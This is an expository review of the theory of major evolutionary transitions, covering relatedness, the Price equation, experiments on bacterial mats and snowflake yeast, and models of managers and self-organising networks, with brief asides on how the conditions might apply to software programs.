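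A unit that has reproduced inside a larger one for long enough may no longer have what it needs to live alone, although nothing prevents a return to independence in principle. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this "contingent irreversibility". The larger unit can still lose a part. For example, some parasites have lost their mitochondria, the compartments that supply complex cells with energy.

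### What the record of life shows

If relatedness matters as much as West and colleagues claim, the way a group forms should predict whether it ever becomes an individual. Cells can form a group by staying together after they divide, or by coming together from different places. Only the first route has led to obligate multicellularity, in which cells can live only as part of a group. Animals, fungi, green plants, and red and brown algae all evolved this way. Cellular slime moulds and some other microbes assemble from separate cells, and all remain facultative (their cells can still live alone).

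Insect colonies show the same pattern. Colonies with permanent workers evolved only where offspring stayed to help a parent that either kept one mate for life or reproduced without sex. Queens of some of today's ants and bees mate with several males, but this behavior evolved after their ancestors were already living in colonies with permanent workers.

This is fairly strong evidence because the pattern holds in two such different kinds of organism, but it is still a correlation. Szathmáry reports that multicellular groups formed by assembly have evolved only four times, always on land, whereas those formed by staying together began in water. Habitat may account for some of the difference. Identical cells are also not enough to make a group one organism, since the cells in clonal groups of the alga *Chlamydomonas* can still live alone.

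West and colleagues apply their two tests to groups that other writers might count as individuals, with the following results.

| Group | Mutual dependence | Negligible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Cellular slime moulds | No | No |
| Legumes and their root bacteria | No | No |
| Birds and mammals that breed cooperatively | No | No |
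| Humans | No | No |

*Melipona* larvae can develop as queens even when the colony needs workers, and 5 to 14% of individuals end up competing for the few queen positions. Social aphids have soldiers, but the breeding females can reproduce without them. Legumes can grow without their bacteria, and some of the bacteria cheat.

West and colleagues include humans in the table without explaining why. The test of dependence is whether breaking up a particular group would stop its members from reproducing. By this test people don't depend on one another, because those who leave one society can usually have children in another. Few city dwellers could raise a child without farmers, but every organism relies on others in this way. A male lion needs a mate and prey, and he is still an individual. Members of a society also have different genes and compete over whose children do well. West and colleagues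 do list cultural evolution among the cases in which their idea of a group with a single interest needs more study.

Szathmáry agrees that human groups are too short-lived to make a transition in the purely biological sense. He keeps them on his list because language lets people negotiate a division of labour with strangers, and because groups with successful customs can grow or attract imitators. He also calls humans weakly "eusocial", the word for insects with non-breeding workers, because grandmothers help to raise children after they stop having their own. This is a reasonable case for a major change in how culture evolves, but it doesn't meet the two tests. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) shows that biologists and philosophers still disagree, and that some of them extend the question to humans joined with AI.

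### Whether there is one theory

Szathmáry's revision did not end the complaint that the list lacks unity. In *Major problems in evolutionary transitions* (2015), O'Malley and Powell criticise both versions on this point, and add that the list neglects events that transformed life, such as the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere. They prefer to organise the subject around metabolism, the ways organisms obtain and exchange energy and materials.

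Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, accepts the complaint and would apply without exception the narrower definition, the appearance of new evolutionary individuals. The major transitions would then include colonial animals such as the Portuguese man o' war, whose many attached members look like a single jellyfish. They would also include *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestor took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago.

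Herron leaves out the rise of oxygen because he does not think importance is a sensible criterion. Biologists disagree about how to measure it, and they cannot know how important a recent transition will become. If the definition required great effects, nobody could ask why some transitions had them and others did not. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to understand how new individuals form. But O'Malley and Powell want to explain what reshaped the living world, and Herron's category leaves out too much for that.

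Another of their objections is that the category mixes unique events with repeated ones. The complex cell arose once, as far as anyone knows, whereas multicellular life arose at least sixteen times by one count that Okasha cites and more than twenty by Szathmáry's. Herron replies that something like the complex cell might have evolved elsewhere if it had not evolved where it did, and that evolution always involves both repeatable and accidental events. That answers the objection, but it is still harder to draw conclusions about how unrelated partners unite than about how relatives do, because there are fewer independent cases and they are often much older.

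O'Malley and Powell also suspect that the theory revives the old idea of a ladder leading up to humans. Herron points out that most transitions did not lead to humans, and that we can't infer from the number of nested levels whether more must follow.

Okasha shares Herron's definition, and *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) also treats the transitions as objectively similar events. But Okasha adds that similar events may still lack a useful common explanation. Every transition presumably required some immediate advantage to the parts and some way of aligning their interests. Someone studying the first cells also wants to know what the compartments were made of and the order of the steps, and principles that apply equally to ant colonies won't explain those details.

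Researchers also risk finding the explanation they expect everywhere. Okasha cites an objection by Paul Rainey and colleagues that microbiologists had begun to call any substance a microbe releases a "public good", without checking whether making it reduced the microbe's fitness or helped other microbes. Okasha concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether a general theory can be specific enough to be useful.

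Szathmáry thinks there is a theory of major transitions, though it explains better than it predicts. He still forecasts that a population is "definitely on its way" to a major transition if units that used to reproduce independently join, gain something from their combination and show some novelty in inheritance. Okasha gives a good reason to doubt the "definitely", since partly cooperative groups, such as slime moulds, may be stable as they are.

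Szathmáry also hopes for a way to measure how far a transition has gone, perhaps by borrowing from the physics of phase transitions such as freezing. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* proposes mathematics of this kind, in which a transition occurs when a certain thermodynamic quantity is equal for the lower-level and higher-level units. Biologists would need to measure that quantity in real populations before they could use it to judge how far a group's transition had gone.

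### Which conditions apply to programs

Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, states the theory without tying it to genes, cells or any other material. She assumes that the units are alive but requires only that they meet Lewontin's three conditions, which programs can also meet. At first, inherited differences in reproductive success exist only among separate units. A transition begins as soon as some of these differences appear among groups, and it ends when they exist only among groups. Biologists can detect the beginning with the Price equation, which separates selection within groups from selection between them.

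Clarke counts a group as real only if a mechanism in the world ties its members' success together. Programs that a researcher has sorted into strong and weak sets don't meet this requirement, since the sets differ in success only because of the sorting. The mechanism may keep similar units together, as when copies of one program always run as a team, or it may make different units depend on each other, as when developers copy two programs only as a pair.

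Hamilton's rule applies to programs if *r* measures similarity in inherited instructions and *B* and *C* count copies. A hundred exact copies of a program have *r* = 1, like the cells of a young embryo. Higher scores on a task matter only if they affect what gets copied. The argument about accelerating returns also applies to agents that lose time whenever they switch tasks, and the conditions for honest signals apply to messages between programs. Lifetime monogamy has no direct counterpart in software, but there are other ways to keep relatedness high. Most animals begin as one cell, which makes all their cells nearly identical, and a team of programs could start each generation from a single copy.

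Mutual dependence may be the hardest condition for software to meet. Bacteria inside a host lose genes partly through copying errors, whereas a computer can copy a file exactly, and unused code takes up little storage. A program could therefore specialise for a long time and still work and be copied without its team. It would become dependent only if errors accumulated, selection favoured smaller programs, or a developer removed the unused parts.

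## How selection moves from the parts to the whole

Once groups begin to differ in reproductive success, selection continues within each group and may favour members that contribute nothing to the group. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price found in the early 1970s, shows how much selection between and within groups each contributes to evolutionary change.

### Selection within and between groups

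Imagine a population that lives in groups of equal size, in which some members cooperate and the rest don't. For each group *k*, let *p*ₖ be the share of cooperators and *W*ₖ the average number of offspring per member. *p̄* and *W̄* are the averages over the whole population, and Δ stands for the change over one generation. If offspring always behave like their parents, then

*W̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*ₖ, *p*ₖ) + E(*W*ₖ Δ*p*ₖ).

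The covariance, Cov, measures selection between groups. It is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member, and zero if all groups do equally well or have the same share of cooperators. The other term on the right measures selection within groups. It is the average, E, of the change in each group's share of cooperators, with more weight given to productive groups. Dividing both terms by *W̄* gives their contributions to the change in the overall share.

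Suppose one group of ten has eight cooperators and another has two. Each member's fitness, meaning its average number of offspring, is 1 plus three times its group's share of cooperators, minus 0.5 if it cooperates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 2 of 10 (0.20) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 3.4 | 1.6 |
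| Average offspring per member | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 23.2 of 30 (0.773) | 2.2 of 15 (0.147) |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups, because cooperators have 0.5 fewer offspring than non-cooperators in the same group. But group A leaves twice as many offspring as group B, so the overall share of cooperators rises from 0.50 to 0.564 (25.4 of 45). The covariance is 0.225 and the within-group term is −0.080. Dividing each by the overall average of 2.25 offspring gives +0.100 from selection between groups and −0.036 from selection within them.

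The gain does not last if the groups stay separate. The overall share of cooperators peaks at 0.65 after three generations and falls below 0.50 by the eighth. By then, group A makes up more than 99% of the population, so it has almost no competition left, while the share of non-cooperators within it keeps growing.

Breaking up the groups and forming new ones can restore the differences between them, depending on how the new groups form. In a group of ten, each additional cooperator raises everyone's fitness by 0.3, including its own. If groups form at random, a cooperator gives up 0.5 and gets back only this 0.3, so cooperation declines. Cooperation would spread in random groups of five, because each cooperator would get back 0.6. Cooperators do best if each group grows from a single founder. They then live only with other cooperators and have 3.5 offspring each, while members of groups without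 cooperators have one. Hamilton's rule gives the same result, since a single founder makes relatedness as high as possible.

A positive covariance can arise even when group life has no effect. Suppose that a trait gives its bearer two offspring instead of one and has no effect on anyone else. With the same two groups, the equation's term for selection between groups is still +0.06, because group A contains more individuals with the trait. To find out whether the group contributes anything, an experimenter has to compare its success with what its members would achieve without it.

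### Counting members and counting groups

In this example, a group is successful if its members leave many offspring, whether or not the group itself produces new groups. Biologists call this multilevel selection 1. In multilevel selection 2, a group's success is the number of new groups it produces. The two measures can rank the same groups differently. If group A grows to 30 members and stays together, while group B grows to 15 and splits into three groups of five, A has done better by the number of members and B by the number of groups.

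In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) summarise the philosopher Samir Okasha's 2006 account of how a group's fitness relates to the fitness of its members. At the start of a transition, the group's fitness is just the average fitness of its members. Later it is a separate quantity proportional to that average, and by the end it is no longer proportional. In his more recent review, Okasha adds that a group can evolve adaptations of its own only if selection between groups outweighs selection within them.

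A new individual requires the second kind of selection, because Lewontin's requirements apply to groups only if groups have parents and offspring. But reproducing as a group is a complicated ability, and selection among reproducing groups can't explain how groups first came to reproduce.

### Groups that reproduce because of their surroundings

One solution is that the environment initially provides the conditions for selection between groups. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat (2024) defines an ecological scaffold as an environmental structure that lets individuals at one level realise Darwinian properties at a higher level. His example is a model he published with Andrew Black and Paul Rainey in 2020. Food lies in separate patches, and a single cell founds the population in each patch. Its descendants multiply until the food runs out, and then their numbers fall. At regular intervals,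 wind or water carries single cells to fresh patches, and patches with more living cells at that time found more new ones. Patches therefore differ, leave unequal numbers of offspring patches, and resemble their parents, even though the cells have not evolved any trait that serves the group.

Whether fast or slow growth evolves depends on when cells disperse. Fast-growing cells always outcompete slow-growing ones inside a patch. If dispersal comes while food is still plentiful, patches of fast growers also contain the most cells, so selection favours fast growth at both levels. If it comes long after the food has gone, most of the fast growers have died and patches of slow growers send out more founders, so slower growth evolves over the generations. Nitschke, Black and colleagues (2023) emphasise the importance of founding each patch from one cell, a bottleneck that reduces competition inside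 the patch.

A division of labour can also evolve in the model. In one version, cells could produce helpers that neither divided nor dispersed but made it easier for other cells in the patch to disperse. With late dispersal, helpers evolved and settled at about 15% of all births. With early dispersal, helpers generally did not evolve, because cells that produced them multiplied more slowly than cells that didn't.

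These patches are not organisms. If the barriers between them disappeared, fast growers would take over again. For a transition to go further, the groups have to evolve their own replacements for what the environment supplied, a process Bourrat calls endogenization. For example, cells might evolve a matrix that holds them together without a patch around them.

### Bacterial mats with a life cycle

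Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, used glass vials as a scaffold. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* uses up the oxygen in still broth. Mutants that produce a glue stay attached after they divide and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making glue takes resources, so new mutants that don't make it soon spread through the mat as cheats, and the mat eventually collapses.

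The researchers gave these smooth, glueless mutants a second role as the mat's reproductive cells. As Rainey describes, the mutants become part of how the mat reproduces, whereas a contagious tumour escapes from the animal it arose in.

One generation of mats took nine days. During the first six days, a mat grown from a single sticky cell had to stay intact and produce smooth cells. The researchers then moved the smooth cells to a fresh vial, where they had three days to produce sticky cells again by mutation. One cell of the most common sticky type founded the next mat. In a first trial, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced enough smooth cells in time.

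The main experiment divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it. About five of the eight failed in each generation. After ten generations, evolved mats left more offspring mats than ancestral ones did when competing with a common reference strain, but each evolved mat contained fewer cells. The lines had become better at producing the next type of cell early and reliably.

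In a comparison treatment, only sticky cells passed from one mat to the next, so cheats played no part in reproduction. These mats also left more offspring, but they contained more cells, and they succeeded because their cells had improved. The same is true of the fast breeders in the arithmetic above, where groups differ in success only because their members do.

In the fittest line, Hammerschmidt and colleagues found a genetic switch. A gene needed for making glue contains seven copies of the DNA letter G in a row. A mutation in a DNA repair gene, *mutS*, made copying errors in such runs more common. An extra G turned glue production off, and losing it turned production back on. When the researchers restored the normal repair gene, the line switched much less reliably. This is good evidence that selection among groups can produce a trait that helps the groups reproduce. But the switch arose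 in only one of the 15 populations, and the researchers still supplied the vials, set the timing and moved the cells.

### Whether fitness can decouple

The mats did better while the cells in them seemed to do worse. The biologist Richard Michod introduced the term "fitness decoupling" for this pattern in the 1990s. In his account, cooperating and controlling conflict transfer fitness from the cells to the group, and the divergence between the two indicates that a transition is under way.

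Bourrat and colleagues, who include Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey from the original experiment, now argue that the two kinds of fitness can never come apart. Let *c*ⱼ be the number of groups that contain *k*ⱼ cells. The total number of cells is

*n* = Σ *k*ⱼ*c*ⱼ.

Once the mix of group sizes has settled, the number of groups of each size, *c*ⱼ, multiplies by the same factor λ in every time step. The total number of groups and the total number of cells, *n*, therefore also multiply by λ. If fitness is the long-run rate of growth, it equals ln λ for both groups and cells. For example, if 100 mats with an average of a million cells become 200 mats of the same average size, the number of cells has doubled too. The only exception is a population whose groups keep getting larger or smaller forever.

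The bacterial experiment seemed to show otherwise because it measured cells and mats over different periods. It counted the cells in a mat after six days but followed the mats through a whole life cycle. A line with fewer cells on day six can have more living descendants several cycles later, because more of its mats survive to reproduce.

Fitness can also appear to decouple when we estimate how well the cells would do alone. Round yeast cells do best singly, for instance, whereas elongated cells pack better into a cluster. Evolution in clusters therefore produces cells that would do worse alone. Group life favours a different compromise in the trade-off the cells face, but it does not transfer fitness from one level to another. Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking instead for mutations that break such a trade-off in a way that single cells could not, as cyanobacteria did when different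 cells took over photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation.

The proof is convincing, and it changes the interpretation of the 2014 result but doesn't invalidate it. The mats evolved better switching even though this reduced their cell numbers. This shows that selection over the mat's life cycle outweighed selection for rapid growth inside it, as Okasha's condition requires.

### What happens when lineages mix or stop dying

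The researchers had kept the smooth cells from different mats apart, which would be hard in nature. In a pond, for example, cells that leave mats on separate reeds swim in the same water. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the effect of mixing these cells in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* (2020). They pooled the smooth cells from all surviving mats in a population of eight and used the pool to start the next phase in all eight vials. Each new mat still grew from one sticky cell. The three treatments had the following results after ten generations.

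| Treatment | Offspring mats | Cells per mat |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth cells reproduce the mat, lineages separate | More | Fewer |
| Smooth cells reproduce the mat, lineages mixed | No significant change | More |
| Sticky cells reproduce the mat, lineages separate | More | More |

A single-cell bottleneck was therefore not enough to improve the mats' reproduction when their reproductive cells had to compete in a common pool. Rose and colleagues traced this to a trade-off among 15 ancestral lines, in which those with denser sticky cells switched less readily between the two cell types (a correlation of −0.705). Lineages kept separate succeeded by switching, but mixing favoured those that produced the most sticky cells. A simulation with the same trade-off showed the same difference.

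Mixing also made the groups more alike. If one mat happens to produce smooth cells early, its descendants can dominate the pool and then all eight vials. Rose and colleagues inferred this from the identical appearance of the new mats and did not measure it directly. The inference fits the Price equation, whose between-group term is zero when groups do not differ. Re-forming groups from a common pool can therefore sustain cooperation when groups succeed by contributing many members, but it can prevent groups from evolving as parents and offspring.

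In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025), Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues compared the line that had evolved the switch with a version in which they had repaired *mutS*. They propagated 48 lineages of each for ten more generations in standard vials, and another 48 of each in vials about twice as wide. The wide vials were a harder test, since 40 of 96 mats collapsed there in the first cycle, against 3 of 96 in standard vials.

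Lines with the switch had far fewer extinctions. Without it, all the lineages in wide vials would have died out by the third generation if a mutation in another repair gene, *mutL*, had not created a new way of switching. Every lineage that survived to the end descended from the one vial where this mutation arose. When Doulcier and colleagues reversed the mutation, most of the advantage disappeared, so the lineage's success was not due to luck alone. In standard vials without the switch, many lineages died and others replaced them, but there was no overall improvement, and the surviving lineages seem to have lasted by chance.

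The lines with the switch got worse in standard vials, where they had at first performed almost as well as possible. Doulcier and colleagues think this was because so few groups died. When almost every group survives, there is little selection between groups, and selection among cells can erode the traits that made the groups successful. A group-level adaptation may therefore persist only if groups keep competing.

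Rodriguez Sanchez studied two lineages with developmentally regulated life cycles and found that their history of mutations also determined how reliably they completed the cycle. In another bacterial experiment, however, Barnett (2025) found that selection among lineages assembled a trait useful to the lineage and then refined it step by step, rather than just preserving a lucky mutation.

### Snowflake yeast

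Yeast can form separate groups that reproduce without glass walls between them. When a mutation disables the gene *ACE2*, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers and form a branching cluster that resembles a snowflake. As the cluster grows, mechanical stress breaks off pieces, which become new clusters. Large clusters sink faster, so researchers select for size by letting a culture stand briefly and transferring only what has sunk.

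The cells in a snowflake yeast cluster are nearly identical because they descend from one another. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast with yeast that forms clumps from cells of different origins. Under the same selection for growth and sinking, the clumping yeast improved mainly by growing faster, while the snowflake yeast improved mainly because its groups survived the sinking test better. This agrees with the bacterial results and with the pattern that West and colleagues found in the history of life.

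Bozdag began an experiment on snowflake yeast in 2018 in William Ratcliff's laboratory at Georgia Tech, and reports that it has passed 1,500 days, or about 7,500 generations. Within the first 600 daily rounds, clusters in populations that grew without oxygen became about 20,000 times larger and visible to the naked eye. They also became more than 10,000 times tougher, going from weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood. Their cells had become longer, which reduced crowding, and their branches had become entangled, so that breaking one connection no longer split the cluster. This toughness is a property of the cluster, but it results from changes in the shape of individual cells.

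Some of the change came from duplication of the whole genome. Tong and Datta (2025) analysed 1,000 rounds of the experiment and found that yeast with two sets of chromosomes had evolved four sets within the first 50 days. Doubled genomes are usually unstable in the laboratory, but these persisted, apparently because they produce larger, longer cells, which form larger clusters. Ratcliff calls the discovery "completely serendipitous" in Georgia Tech's *Scientists uncover key mechanism in evolution*.

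Large yeast clusters should have trouble feeding the cells inside them, since volume grows faster than surface. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* shows that they can keep growing exponentially without having evolved any organ for transport. As the cells feed, they change the density of the liquid around them, and in clusters above a certain size this creates currents that bring in fresh nutrients. The environment thus performs part of the function of a circulatory system, much as the vials performed part of the process of reproduction for the bacteria.

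There are also early signs of diversity. In one population, a single ancestor gave rise to small and large clusters that specialised in different parts of the daily routine and coexisted over 715 transfers. In *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection*, Baselga-Cervera, Medina-Chávez and colleagues (2025) studied differences among genetically identical multicellular yeast and found support for switching between two states. Such switching is not itself a division of labour, but it might provide raw material for one.

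Rose and Hammerschmidt, in *What do we mean by multicellularity?*, class both snowflake yeast and the cheat-embracing bacterial mats as multicellular individuals, because the groups reproduce and selection can act on them. They reserve "organism" for groups whose cells can no longer live independently. By that standard, neither the yeast nor the mats have completed a transition, and neither meets West and colleagues' test of mutual dependence.

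*Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* (2026) describes clusters of yeast spreading without any selection for sinking. Clustering and single-celled yeast grew together and were repeatedly diluted for more than 100 generations. In strains that lacked *CLN3*, a gene that helps to start cell division, the clustering type outcompeted the single-celled type. Selection for large groups is the usual explanation for the success of snowflake yeast, but groups may also sometimes spread as a side effect of selection on the cell cycle, before group size brings any benefit.

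The other study concerns cheats from outside the group. In a different yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a single-celled strain evolved alongside snowflake clusters. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes how these single cells attach to the clusters and sink with them, while growing faster than the clusters' own cells. Growing from a single cell protects a group against cheats descended from other founders only as long as those cheats can't enter the group or attach to it.

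## Whether a new level needs a controller

No cell in the bacterial mats or the yeast clusters directed the others, although the researchers intervened a good deal from outside. Turchin left open whether the mechanism that controls the parts must be a separate part or can be spread among all of them. Some theorists think a group of competitors needs a powerful member to organise it, while others think the parts can organise themselves through changes in how they affect one another.

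### Shared controls

In a forest, each tree has to grow as tall as its neighbours or live in their shade, so all the trees put resources into height and none gets more light than if all had stayed short. Heylighen and Campbell use this example in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995) to show that what is best for each member can be bad for the group. They add that evolution improves members faster than groups because a group has many more possible arrangements. If each of ten members can behave in four ways, the group has 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

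They propose a shared control as the remedy, where a control is whatever determines how a member acts, such as its genes or beliefs. If all ten members have to carry the same control, whatever is good for one copy is good for the others, and the million combinations shrink to four. Ant colonies come close to this. The workers are genetically similar and leave reproduction to the queen, so a gene for rebellion in a worker cannot spread.

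People in a group can all reproduce, so Heylighen and Campbell look for their shared controls in culture. If learners tend to adopt the majority view, a belief that starts with a small lead soon spreads through the group. Groups then become uniform inside and different from one another, and under the Price equation this is when selection between groups can have the most effect. The drawback is what Heylighen and Campbell call "clique selfishness", or solidarity within the group and hostility to outsiders.

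Heylighen and Campbell find four kinds of social control in larger groups. People who meet face to face monitor one another. Internalised restraint, such as the fear of punishment after death, works even when nobody is watching. Legal control relies on police and courts, and in markets everyone's selfish choices limit what any one person can charge. Only legal control clearly involves a separate part that pursues an explicit goal, and no state could afford to rely on it alone, since that would require a police officer next to every citizen.

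Bodies and insect colonies have even less central control. Cells in an embryo switch their neighbours' activities on and off, and ants coordinate through about a dozen chemical signals that they release automatically. In Heylighen and Campbell's account, selection among whole bodies and whole colonies keeps these signals working together.

Heylighen and Campbell count any constraint that makes individuals act more for the benefit of their group as social control. The psychologist William Powers used a stricter definition, which requires a goal, a sensor and a comparison between the two, and concluded that societies have no control systems. A shared gene or belief doesn't meet Powers's definition either. A thousand ants with similar genes, for example, may behave alike without anything checking the state of the colony. A thousand copies of one AI model may also behave alike without anything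 checking the state of the group, but they have a shared control in Heylighen and Campbell's sense until someone retrains some of them separately.

### What a manager could add

Stewart (2020) argues in *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions* that every major cooperative transition occurs because managers emerge. Managers are powerful entities that benefit from organising smaller ones into a cooperative, and they can themselves evolve.

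A manager could make cooperation worthwhile for each member of a group. Suppose each member of a group of ten can give up 1 unit to produce 3, which all ten share equally. If everyone contributes, each gains 2. But a member gets back only 0.3 from its own contribution, so anyone who stops is better off by 0.7. Suppose a manager then takes a tenth of what the group produces and fines those who don't contribute 0.8. A member who stops now saves 0.73 but loses 0.8 to the fine, so everyone contributes. Each member gains 1.7, and the manager collects 3. Because the manager earns more when the members produce more, selection among managers favours those that organise their groups well.

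It also favours managers that take more. With a large enough fine, this manager could take almost two-thirds of the yield and leave the members only slightly better off than without cooperation. Beyond that point, they would do better to leave if they could. Heylighen and Campbell have a similar worry about human groups, where coordination is so useful that a group may still gain from it while its leaders live off the other members.

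Heylighen and Campbell support the claim about usefulness with a line of laboratory experiments that Bavelas began around 1950. Five people each held a few playing cards and had to find the best poker hand among all their cards. Some groups sent every message through one person at the hub, some could use any channel, and some sat in a circle where each person could reach only two neighbours. The groups with a hub did best, even when the least able member was the hub, and the circles did worst. Groups that could use any channel drifted towards using a hub. Heylighen and Campbell do not claim that the task was representative, and the participants may have brought their own culture's ideas about teamwork. Still, the players had a common goal and nobody needed restraining. A hub can therefore arise because it handles information well, without the power that Stewart's managers have.

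### Managers in the Game of Life

Peter Turney looked for managers in a much simpler world, John Conway's Game of Life. It is played on a grid where each square is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes alive if exactly three are. In a two-player version, the Immigration Game, one starting pattern is red and the other blue, and each square that comes alive takes the colour of most of its three live neighbours. The colour that has grown more by the end wins.

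Turney's program, Model-S, evolves starting patterns that are good at this game. Patterns that win more contests have more offspring, with mutations. The program also occasionally fuses two patterns into one. *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life* (Turney, 2019) found that a small amount of fusion significantly raised the fitness of the population.

*Evolution of Symbiosis in the Game of Life* (Turney, 2022) adds colours to show what the parts of a fused pattern do. In its Management Game, one part starts red and the others blue. A new square of mixed ancestry turns orange if the red part's descendants were the majority among its three live neighbours, and green if they were the minority. If orange squares outnumber green ones after 1,000 steps, the red part is a manager. Otherwise it is a worker. Each part takes a turn as the red one.

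An earlier version of the study covered 20 runs, which produced 400,000 patterns. Of these, 910 were new fusions.

| Parts in the whole | Fused patterns | With exactly one manager |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 585 | 403 (69%) |
| 3 | 129 | 102 (79%) |
| 4 | 196 | 146 (74%) |

At each size, wholes with one manager were the most common and grew best, although four-part wholes with zero or two managers did nearly as well. In the later version, with 40 runs, Turney compared the most and least prolific members of 210 families of fused patterns. The most prolific group contained 40 more wholes with one manager and 43 fewer with none than the least prolific group.

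Part of this result follows from the way Turney counts. In a whole with two parts, changing which part is red swaps the orange and green squares. One part is therefore a manager whenever the orange and green totals differ, and the two parts can never both be managers. The 182 pairs without a manager must all have been ties. A pattern that dies out also has no orange or green squares, which makes every part a worker. Patterns that fail to grow would therefore tend to lack managers even if leadership had no effect on growth.

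The same comparison showed a larger difference in how often the parts benefited from being together. Turney removed each part and measured how much it grew alone. The prolific group had 74 more wholes in which every part grew more inside the whole than alone. He concludes that selection for mutual benefit was stronger than selection for management.

Whether a part was the manager also depended heavily on its partners. In two-part wholes, the part that grew more when alone was the manager 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In four-part wholes, the part that grew most when alone was the manager 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

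The manager plays a leading role in producing live squares, but it does not control the whole in the strict sense. It has no goal for the whole and does nothing to restore the pattern after a disturbance. It also cannot tax its partners or stop them from reproducing, because a program outside the game decides which patterns fuse and which have offspring. Turney's experiments show that successful wholes often have one dominant contributor, but they do not test Stewart's claim that managers ensure cooperation benefits those who cooperate.

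### Organisation in the relations among parts

The other answer comes from neural networks, in which many simple units affect one another through links of different strengths. A network stores what it has learned in the pattern of links, and no unit is in charge. In the simplest kind of learning, called Hebbian, a link grows stronger when the units it joins are active together. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) applied such principles to evolution. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argued that the similarity is more than an analogy, because selection on the relations among living things has the same effect as simple learning.

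*Design for an Individual* (Watson, Levin and Buckley, 2022) applies this idea to the origin of new individuals. A member of a community gains by strengthening the relations that currently help it and weakening those that harm it. Hebb's rule makes the same changes, and they require no information about the community as a whole.

An example with four agents shows how this can improve a group. Suppose that A, B, C and D each use one of two file formats. A and B exchange many files, as do C and D, so the link within each pair has a strength of 1. The four links between the pairs each have a strength of 0.2. For each of its links, an agent gains the link's strength if the agent at the other end uses the same format, and loses that amount otherwise. An agent switches formats whenever this would raise its total, and the agent that would gain the most switches first.

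The group can settle in two ways. If everyone uses the same format, each agent gets 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, for a total of 5.6. If each pair has its own format, each agent gets 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, for a total of 2.4. The divided group stays divided because an agent that switched alone would no longer match its closest partner and would get −0.6. Of the 16 possible starting positions, 14 lead to a common format and two to the divided state.

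The links can also change slowly. Each time the agents settle, links between agents with the same format grow by 0.01 and the other links shrink by 0.01, which benefits both agents on each link. A shock then gives every agent a random format, and they settle again. Links within pairs always grow. Links between pairs grow after 14 shocks out of 16, on average, and shrink after the other two, for a net gain of 0.0075 per round. After about 120 rounds, links within pairs have reached a strength of 2.2 and links between pairs a strength of 1.1. An agent in a divided group now loses as much through its two distant links as it gains through its close one, and once the links grow a little further, it switches format. From then on, all 16 starting positions lead to a common format.

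No agent compared the two outcomes or told the others what to do. The links record only whether two agents matched, so rounds that end in one format also make agreement on the other more likely. This is a small example of what Watson, Levin and Buckley call generalisation, in which a network becomes more likely to reach good states it has rarely or never visited.

Without shocks, a group that starts out divided will strengthen its division, and after about 140 rounds a common format is no longer stable. Hebb's rule reinforces the states the group visits most often, so it helps only if better states are also easier to reach, which is often true but not guaranteed.

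Watson, Levin and Buckley describe a much larger test by Daniel Power in 2019. He simulated a community of species whose abundances stood for the numbers in a Sudoku grid. Species that stood for conflicting entries, such as two sixes in the same row, competed strongly. At first the community settled into solutions with many conflicts. Power then let selection act on traits that changed how the species affected one another, while shocks repeatedly reset their abundances. Selection acted only on the individual species, but under some conditions the community evolved to find better solutions, and in many cases it solved puzzles that people find very hard.

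### From a better community to a new individual

Watson, Levin and Buckley acknowledge that these models have not produced a transition in individuality. In Power's model, the species still reproduce separately, and the community does not produce offspring communities.

They think the missing ingredient is a particular kind of dependence among the parts. Suppose that two cells do well only if one reproduces and the other does different work. The best job for each cell then depends on what the other is doing. Logicians call this "exclusive or". This dependence makes inheritance difficult. If a group grows from a single cell, its members start out identical and have no fixed difference that would divide the work. If it reproduces by splitting, it can keep both kinds of cell, but selection inside the group then favours whichever kind multiplies faster.

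One solution is for identical cells to specialize in response to one another, as the cells of a body do. Another is for partners to remain different but reproduce together, as the chromosomes in a cell do. Watson, Levin and Buckley cite 2016 simulations by Tudge and colleagues in which selection produced the first solution in pairs. However, the members of each pair were genetically identical from the beginning, so the model started with much of the higher-level unit whose origin it would need to explain.

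The file-format network could not have solved this problem for larger groups because its links are symmetrical, and a single layer of such links cannot represent "exclusive or". Watson, Levin and Buckley therefore expect a transition to require some depth, meaning that some parts commit first and others respond. They have shown the necessary elements in separate models, but not yet together in one.

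This requirement brings their account closer to Stewart's. A part that commits early can influence many others, so it is well placed to evolve into a controller, but it isn't one until it also responds to what the others do. *Goal Assembly as a Formalism of Evolvable Design* (Czégel, 2025) suggests that conflict between levels might cause top-down regulation to evolve. This formal proposal reverses Turchin's order, since the controller would appear after the parts had formed a larger system.

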